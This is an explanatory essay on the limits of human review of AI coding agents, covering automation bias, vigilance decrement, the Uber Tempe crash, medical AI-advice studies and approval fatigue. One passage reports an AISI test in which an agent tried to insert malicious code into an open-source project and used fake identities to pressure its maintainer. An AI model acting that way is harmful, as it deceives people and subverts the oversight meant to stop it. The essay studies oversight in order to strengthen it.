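The examiners compared images, and no AI system was involved, so the percentages do not transfer directly to code review. Ulery and colleagues also chose difficult pairs, and the participants knew they were being tested. But the retest removed several of the links that affect the lone developer. The examiners had no earlier approval to defend, and seven months had passed since any mood or deadline that affected their first answers. Mostly their skill and their way of judging prints carried over. A developer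 who approves a plan at ten o'clock and merges the code at eleven also carries over the morning's assumptions and interests, so 30% is probably optimistic for them.

A delay alone may not make one person's second review much more independent of the first. In one study, examiners judged whether crime-scene prints were clear enough to use, and they repeated 92% of their decisions after about a week and 90% after seven months. The study has no comparable figure for a gap of an hour.

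### When one person is the last barrier

A shared reviewer can also become the backup for automatic protections, often without anyone deciding that one person should replace them all. This happened before a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car's software was driving, and one human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains why the automatic protections did not work.

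Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path correctly. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left but did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car gave no alert when this delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then, hard braking could not prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and planned to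 slow down gradually.

The car, a Volvo, also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The car's automatic braking avoided her in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

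Uber had a technical reason for each of these choices, but each one also gave the operator more to do. She had to notice any hazard that the software misjudged, respond without a warning during the delay, and brake in emergencies in place of the Volvo's own system. A diagram might have shown these as separate layers, each with a human backup, but the same person was the backup for all of them.

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

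The operator's phone was streaming a television show while she drove. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Because the operator was the backup for every automatic protection, her distraction left all of them without one.

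The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause. Fatigue was not a factor. The Board also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. The pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed. The Board concluded that Uber had removed one layer of protection by switching off the Volvo systems without fully replacing them, and another by removing the second operator, which also increased the demands on the one who remained. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

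Nobody can know whether a second operator would have prevented the crash, since that person's main job was to record events and they might have been looking at the laptop. But the NTSB also considered the second operator a reminder of the driver's responsibilities, and it is hard to imagine the driver watching television for most of the trip with a colleague in the next seat. Even a second person who misses the hazard can protect a layer by noticing that the first has stopped doing the job.

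When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and assigned the passenger to monitor the road as a backup. It also kept the Volvo systems on, removed the braking delay and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

Supervising AI agents is more like road testing than fingerprint work, because both involve a person watching a machine that usually performs well. The main difference is that Uber's operator had seconds to act, while a code reviewer can usually take as long as the decision needs. But software teams can concentrate responsibility in the same way. A team might switch off an automated test because it raises too many false alarms, separately let the agent run more commands without asking, and justify both decisions by pointing to the developer who reviews the pull request.

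The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a case in which a human reviewer resisted pressure from an AI agent. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Fake identities can make one agent's opinion look like the agreement of several people, which is a particular danger for a reviewer who is reassured by the number of supporters.

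AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against misuse, and it had no monitoring designed to block harmful actions during the test. That left an outside maintainer, who was not part of the test, to stop the code. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. One refusal is good evidence that a person can stop such an attempt, but it is not enough to estimate how often people would miss one. AISI also cautions that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

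### The case for a single overseer

There are good reasons to give one person all the checkpoints. The developer who asked for the script knows what it is for and what the agent has already tried. Mitchell and colleagues write that effective oversight requires tracking an agent's goals, current state and earlier actions. A colleague who first sees the work as a finished pull request has to reconstruct this context, and under time pressure may check only whether the code is tidy.

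A single overseer also has clear responsibility, because nobody else will catch a mistake and everyone knows whom to ask about it afterwards. Information also can't get lost in a handover. If the developer learns while discussing the plan that some customers pay annually and rarely log in, they can use that knowledge at the merge, whereas a note to a colleague might leave it out.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss a related argument that the agent is the author of the code, so the person who invoked it is already an independent reviewer. On that view, someone other than the author helped review about 66% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of those that people wrote. If the agent is only a tool, the person who invoked it is checking their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25%. The data cannot show which description is right.

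When the same developer reviews both an agent's plan and its code, the second review can be useful for catching the agent's slips but poor for catching its misunderstandings. If the developer approves a correct plan and the agent then writes code that deletes the wrong table, the developer sees that mistake for the first time when reading the code. If the mistake is in the plan, the developer has already accepted it, and reading the code means checking their own decision.

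Clear responsibility is weaker protection than it may seem. Uber's operator almost certainly knew that it was her job to watch the road. She was the only person in the car, had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's rules allowed it to fire operators for using a phone at the wheel, and a camera was pointed at her.

Organisations can reduce the risk of losing information at a handover. When Uber brought back the second operator, it gave the two people distinct duties and trained them to communicate with each other. There is little evidence on how well this worked, because Uber had restricted its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

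The strongest argument for letting a developer hold several checkpoints is that they know the context. That is a reason to involve them at every step, but not to make them the only reviewer. A second reviewer takes time, though, and in the fingerprint study a different examiner would have caught only ten more errors per 1,000 comparisons than the same examiner looking again. For changes that are easy to undo, that gain may not justify a colleague's time. Software teams already seem to make similar choices. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that people skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

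By contrast, mistakenly deleting customers' accounts is expensive and may be irreversible, and the mistake comes from a misunderstanding that the developer has already accepted once. The developer can remain responsible for the script, but somebody who had no part in approving the plan should check the list of accounts before the script runs.

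## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The colleague who checks the list of accounts may have seen the agent produce fifty correct lists and be tempted to approve the fifty-first after a glance. Researchers call this tendency complacency or automation bias. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than the situation requires, usually because the system has worked well so far. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

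Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the coding agent lists the risky lines in its script but leaves out the one-year login rule, a developer who reads only the listed lines would miss the rule. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. The developer would make one by running the script on the agent's advice while a payments page on the next screen shows that many of the selected customers paid last week.

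### Skitka's flight experiment

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students operating a simple flight simulation. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could check any announcement by looking at another part of the screen.

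Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Although students with the aid scored better overall, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

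| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it. The "about 6" is the total for students without the aid minus the other figures for that group.

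The aid helped its users get about eleven more events right, but led them to get about six others wrong. A student who ignored the gauges and always followed the aid would have scored 88, almost the same as the students who were supposed to be supervising it. Those students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve errors, but they also made about five mistakes on events the aid had got right.

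An aid like this is worth having if an organisation only wants good average results. But a reviewer at a checkpoint is there to catch the system's errors, and the students missed the unannounced events nearly fourteen times as often with the aid as without it.

On average, the students thought the aid announced only about 81% of events, well below the true figure, so overconfidence in it does not explain the result. Students who said afterwards that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though the way they used it may have led them to that view. They were playing a low-stakes simulation, but Skitka reports that automation bias also appeared among pilots in a companion study.

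### Attention and the cost of checking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide limited attention. Someone with several things to do takes attention away from whatever seems to need it least, and a machine that has worked well seems to need very little. Each time the person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one becomes easier. Noticing a failure brings their attention back for a while.

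This account predicts that complacency will be worst when people are busy. In experiments, people do overlook many more failures when they have other tasks than when watching the machine is their only job. Coding agents make it easy to divide attention this way because they can work for a long time without help. *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated trade article in Pipeline Mag, describes interviews by Google DeepMind in which 10 of 12 people said they watched agents to catch errors. Eleven of the 12 drifted to other work while the agent ran.

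Parasuraman and Manzey found the same pattern in experts and novices. They also described people who looked at a reading that contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway, apparently without registering the reading. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked it.

Skitka's results fit the account only partly. The joystick task competed for the students' attention, but students with the aid did no better at it than students without one, and they reported just as much effort. If the aid freed some of their attention, it's not clear what they used it for.

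Checking less can also be perfectly sensible. Suppose an agent's requests are wrong one time in 200, a proper check takes five minutes and catches 90% of errors, and a typical error takes two hours to repair. Checking then saves about half a minute of repair work per request, on average:

1/200 × 0.9 × 120 minutes = 0.54 minutes

A developer who skips the five-minute check and repairs the occasional mistake saves a lot of time overall. The psychologist Neville Moray made the related point that someone who checks a reliable instrument exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures, so a miss doesn't prove that the person was complacent.

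If the error would wrongly delete thousands of accounts and waste 2,000 hours, the same five-minute check saves nine hours on average. But both requests look alike on the screen, and a developer who has learned to click "approve" from a hundred harmless ones is likely to click it again. The developer also estimates the agent's error rate from only the errors they have noticed. Skipping the check saves the developer five minutes, but someone else may have to apologise to the customers.

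Reviewers have less reason to check an agent as it becomes more reliable. If it makes a tenth as many errors, each check is a tenth as likely to find one. But if reviewers who used to miss 10% of errors now miss all of them, just as many errors get through as before, and the organisation is no safer.

### Experiments with AI advice

One of the largest effects in recent experiments on professionals advised by AI, or by what they believed was AI, comes from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what was supposedly a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right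 but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Expertise therefore helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the AI, and a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long. The figures show how strongly a suggestion can influence a specialist's judgement, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

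Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined whether doctors notice when an accurate tool starts making more errors. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In the experiment, it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

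The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong, they must have followed wrong advice 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same, but they became less confident in them. From the second block on, participants' answers with the AI's advice were less accurate than this group's first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI.

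In the last block, the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they can't say how much of the final drop came from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatch. But the participants who answered first had already encountered the mismatch before they saw the advice, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain why their answers then got worse.

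The closest evidence to the coding workflow comes from an Anthropic study, *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers gave 50 specialists in causal inference (estimating cause and effect from data) an hour-long analysis to do with Claude Code, and asked them to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme. The analysis involved four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The participants did not know this, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly.

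The participants chose the agent's favoured answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even when they had already taken a position, they switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the study.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four technical decisions were enough to predict 82% of participants' recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers registered their main analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

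Both answers to each question were defensible, so following the agent was never an error, and the experiment doesn't measure how often people miss errors. The agent was also told to take sides, which probably strengthened its influence. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the subject was new to all of them. But an ordinary agent also favors some answers. Cornelißen reports that without instructions to take sides, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

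The answers participants wrote afterwards are more worrying for oversight than the 86%. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Organisations often ask reviewers for written reasons as proof that they have thought about a decision. In this experiment, those reasons would have looked like a specialist's independent judgement, and a second reviewer would have read the agent's arguments again under a colleague's name.

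### When people override too much

Sometimes people ignore an AI that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but the cardiologists did only slightly better when they could see its results. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and they kept making them even when the AI pointed to the correct diagnosis.

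The heart-sound trial contains a milder example. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct advice. The same people later accepted many of its wrong recommendations.

Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a person may also matter. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded the same student work with the same recommended marks. The researchers told some experts that the marks came from an AI and others that they came from a person. When a recommended mark was harsher than the expert would have given, experts raised it more if they believed an AI had set it. Parker reports that the gap between the recommended mark and the expert's was 22% larger under the AI label.

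The experiment shows that people judge identical work differently depending on where they think it came from, and that they can judge it less favorably when they think it came from an AI. It doesn't prove that the experts overrode the AI too much. If the harsh marks were unfair, the experts who thought they were correcting a machine did a better job than those who thought they were deferring to a human colleague.

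Such results weaken the case for general advice to "be more sceptical". A more sceptical cardiologist would reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice, and a checkpoint needs a reviewer who can tell the two apart. In code review, wrongly rejecting a script usually causes a delay, while wrongly approving one can lead to deleted data. Too many false alarms are still harmful in the long run, because people start to work around the reviewer who raises them.

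AI advice can also help a great deal on average. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* studied doctors who classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Help from the language model DeepSeek-R1 reduced junior doctors' most common error from 88 cases to 21. The doctors also changed 33 of 800 readings from right to wrong, mostly in borderline cases with ambiguous reports. Removing the AI would prevent those 33 errors but bring back a larger number of others.

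### Which remedies work for a single reviewer?

Organisations most often respond to automation bias by telling people to check. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with 144 students and the same kind of aid. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. A further group heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

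The on-screen prompt made no measurable difference. Students who had to verify directives followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 among students who could verify but didn't have to, and the difference was not significant. The explanation reduced the number to 2.59, which is still 43% of the wrong directives. None of these measures reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a directive gives people something to check, while nothing reminds them to look for an event that the aid fails to announce.

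Warnings did little to help either. Skitka told all the students who used the aid that it was fallible, and they believed the warning. In the radiology experiment, years of practice reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

Many researchers expected more from cognitive forcing, which makes people decide before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help in the heart-sound trial. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block the participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The Anthropic participants who had taken a side before the agent contradicted them were not well protected either.

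In the heart-sound study, the participants' first answers were better than their final ones once the AI had deteriorated, so the technique did produce useful judgements, which the participants later revised. An organisation might get more from the technique if it recorded the first answer, did not let the reviewer change it, and sent any disagreement with the AI to somebody else. Schlicker and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

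Explanations have a mixed record of reducing over-reliance on AI. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* cites controlled studies in which explanations or better interfaces reduced it, and others in which showing people an AI's output discouraged them from thinking for themselves. One of these studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), helps explain the difference. Participants tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn by being right.

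That fits the calculation about five-minute checks. An explanation helps when it makes a wrong answer quicker to spot, as when a line drawn through a maze visibly crosses a wall. An argument for the answer doesn't help in the same way. In Anthropic's experiment, the agent gave participants plenty of arguments, and most participants ended up repeating them. Cornelißen adds that the agent seldom explained why a competent specialist might choose the other option, and that on 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the person's view first. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt that asking first is enough by itself.

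Another approach is to show users which choices an agent made without asking them. Pipeline Mag describes two 2026 studies of such interfaces, one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto and the other from the University of Washington. Users deferred less and considered more alternatives, but the work took more time or mental effort. Neither study involved coding agents or real stakes. A company that judges its tools by how quickly people finish would tend to remove this feature.

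These results support changing the reviewer's task rather than telling the reviewer to be careful. Skitka's experiment suggests that telling developers to read every request carefully will achieve little. A team worried about the deletion script could instead show, beside the button that runs it, how many of the selected accounts have paid in the past month. That number has to come from the payment records, because if the agent writes it, the developer is relying on the agent again.

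### The same wrong answer in front of every reviewer

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a wrong recommendation, like a misleading summary, makes an error harder to catch for everyone who sees it. Skitka's figures give a rough idea of how much harder. Students without the aid missed 3% of the six events that it failed to announce, while students with the aid missed 41%. If two students watched separately and their misses were independent, both would miss about 1 event in 1,000 without the aid and about 1 in 6 with it.

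The second figure assumes that only the aid connects the two students. Some events are harder to notice than others and some students are less attentive, so the true figure could well be higher. The calculation also applies to people who never meet, so Skitka's experiments with real two-person crews are a better guide to people who work side by side.

Reviewers can receive the same AI advice even when they don't see the same screen. Three departments might each ask the same AI system for an analysis, and the 91% figure suggests they would often get the same advice. In *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Heil (2026) quotes the management scholar Nicolai Foss, who argues that organisations may need to distinguish between several human approvals and several independent evaluations, because the first does not guarantee the second.

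A shared bias can also lead reviewers to reject a system's output. If labeling a harsh mark "AI" leads every grader to raise it, agreement between two graders does not confirm that the higher mark is right.

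## Does a reviewer's attention fade over a long session?

A reviewer may check less because the machine is usually right, but time may also wear attention down. A developer who reads the agent's first request of the morning closely may only glance at the sixtieth, even if both are equally likely to be wrong. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a drop in detection as a monitoring task goes on. If it affects reviewers of AI, two people who are both at the end of a long session will both miss an error more often than their average miss rates suggest.

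### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he built to imitate the radar screen. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular steps around a blank white background, and the observer had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

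Mackworth published the work in 1948 and also tested some remedies. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Similarly, Skitka's instructions to verify did little for the students in the flight simulation.

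### Missing a problem or deciding not to report it

A reviewer who starts catching fewer faults may have become worse at telling faulty work from sound work, or may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before objecting. Researchers can separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, by counting false alarms as well as catches.

The theory assumes that each script gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty scripts look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a threshold and reject everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them:

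d′ = z(share of faulty scripts rejected) − z(share of sound scripts rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of faulty scripts rejected) + z(share of sound scripts rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The table shows an invented reviewer at the start of a session and two ways the reviewer might have changed by the end.

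| Reviewer | Faulty scripts rejected | Sound scripts rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

Detection falls from 84% to 69% either way, and only the false alarm rate distinguishes the two changes. Psychologists call an observer with a higher threshold more cautious, meaning more reluctant to report anything, but a reviewer who is cautious in this sense misses more harmful actions, such as the deletion of customers' accounts.

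The distinction affects what an organisation should do. A reviewer who can no longer see the difference probably needs a rest or a better display, while one who sees it but hesitates might do better with an easy way to pass a doubtful script to a colleague.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a higher threshold for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these experiments often make almost no false alarms. The number of false alarms can then barely fall further, so a higher threshold looks like lower sensitivity.

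Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For some participants, the stream also contained the names of other creatures, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared only the responses to the targets and to these lures, the threshold for reporting a target had risen over time but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, but they do not think this justifies concluding that sensitivity never declines. The more recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review point most consistently to a higher threshold and to lapses, moments when the person is not attending at all.

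Researchers also disagree about why this happens. According to depletion theories, as described in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, the task is stressful and demanding, so mental resources run down. According to underload theories, the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. A third explanation is that people at first overestimate how often targets will appear, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this third explanation, but they doubt that any single theory will explain every case.

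The right remedy depends on which theory is correct. Breaks make sense if reviewing uses up a resource, and more varied work if reviewing is dull. If attention fades because reviewers expect few errors, neither may help much, since a rested reviewer still knows that the agent is rarely wrong.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Expectation also helps explain the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger. Targets made up between 2% and 36% of the rows. When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

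A higher threshold is what one would expect from someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible. If a share p of the scripts is faulty, and wrongly approving one is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For the reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives a miss rate of 16% when half the scripts are faulty, 54% when one in ten is, and 83% when one in fifty is. Real people don't follow the formula exactly, but it explains how a reviewer can be sensible and well rested and still miss most errors. The assumption that both mistakes are equally bad does not hold for the deletion script.

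People also seem to give up a search sooner when targets are rare. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) describe a model in which rarity has this effect and also makes people demand stronger evidence, but doesn't change their underlying ability to recognise a target. They also mention an undercover test in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Real weapons are extremely rare in luggage, so the result fits the low-prevalence effect, but without a comparison in which weapons were common, we can't tell how many of the misses were due to rarity.

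An agent that improves therefore makes its reviewers' job harder even if they go on looking at every request.

### The CO-OPS trial

Breast screening has all the conditions for a vigilance decrement: long runs of similar images, few cancers, and serious consequences when a reader misses one. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms. The trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* notes that both normally go through a batch in the same order. If attention fades, both readers will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms.

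The proposed remedy was to have the second reader go through the cases in the opposite order. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this for a year at each of 46 screening centres, more than half of the English service. The analysis covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

Just before a reader opened each batch, typically of about 35 women, software randomly assigned it to one of four arrangements: both readers went forward, both went in reverse, only the first went in reverse, or only the second did. Because both people read some batches in reverse, readers could not tell from their own order which group they were in. Earlier records had suggested that reading in opposite orders might find one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the researchers made the trial large enough to detect a gain of that size.

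| Outcome | Opposite order (596,642 women) | Same order (597,505 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For cancer detection, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 percentage points worse to 0.04 better, so the data are hard to reconcile with even the hoped-for gain of 0.05. The disagreements are informative too. If one reader had been alert while the other was flagging, the two should have disagreed more often when they read in opposite orders, and they did not. (Both groups had two readers, so the trial says nothing about whether a second reader is worth having.)

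Reversing the order could not help much if there was no decline in detection to spread out. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first. The share of women that a reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth case, because readers recalled fewer healthy women.

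A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the steep part of Mackworth's curve. But many readers go through several batches without stopping, and the 2024 follow-up used the trial's records to study readers over as many as 200 cases since their last break of at least 20 minutes. Reading 200 cases takes most of them more than two hours. The researchers also counted 2,046 cancers found within three years of a clear screening result to estimate how many cancers readers had missed.

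Sensitivity still did not fall. By the 200th case, readers were recalling 3.24% of women instead of 4.66%, and spending 55 seconds on each case instead of 74. In signal detection theory, this means d′ stayed about the same and the threshold for recall rose. This part of the work is observational, since readers chose when to take breaks, but the pattern was the same in sessions of every length the researchers examined.

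Readers who raise their threshold for recalling women can miss more cancers. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries raised their thresholds but started from different levels. Readers who recall women on very slight signs can become stricter and miss almost no additional cancers, whereas readers who are already strict begin to miss some. The Norwegian study could not rule out other causes, such as readers leaving difficult cases until later.

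### Why the screening rooms differ from the laboratory

Only 16 of the 46 centres in CO-OPS had systems designed to stop second readers from seeing first readers' decisions, and seeing them might have hidden a decline. In those 16 centres, reading cases in opposite orders also made no difference, with cancer detection again at 0.88% against 0.87%. The analysis of longer sessions used only first readers' decisions, so copying a colleague cannot explain that result.

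Training and feedback are more plausible explanations. The readers were qualified specialists who each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year. They took an annual test, compared their performance with their peers', and worked in centres that reviewed missed cancers every month. Feedback was one of the few things that helped Mackworth's observers. Someone looking for cancer may also care more about the outcome than a volunteer looking for a double jump, though radiologists reading test sets in laboratories have also shown something like the decrement.

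The type of task probably matters as much. A double jump lasts only a moment, so an observer who is daydreaming misses it, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Readers could also slow down over a difficult case and take a break when they wanted one.

A small study of baggage screeners supports the idea that pacing matters. Screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, but detection declined over time when images arrived quickly. Among 608 publications on the vigilance decrement, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies in real working conditions, so there is little field evidence outside breast screening. They conclude that rules limiting continuous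 viewing are a mistake for mammograms but caution against assuming the same for other tasks.

Reviewing a pull request is like reading a mammogram because the code stays still and the reviewer sets the pace. CO-OPS gives some reason to think that an experienced reviewer could read code for two hours without starting to miss more errors. Watching an agent work is closer to the clock test, because each line in the log scrolls past and the next command runs. Uber's test operator in Tempe had a similar task. Software reviewers also get much less feedback than screening readers. A developer who wrongly approves a script may not hear about the mistake for months, if ever.

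### Approval fatigue

Permission requests combine features of both. Like a mammogram, each request stays pending until someone responds, but it also interrupts the developer, and approving it is the quickest way back to work. Approval fatigue means scrutinizing requests less and less after many routine ones.

Developers of agents report very high approval rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped reading. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This suggests that people do object when a question seems worth their time, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

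A better test is to include a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

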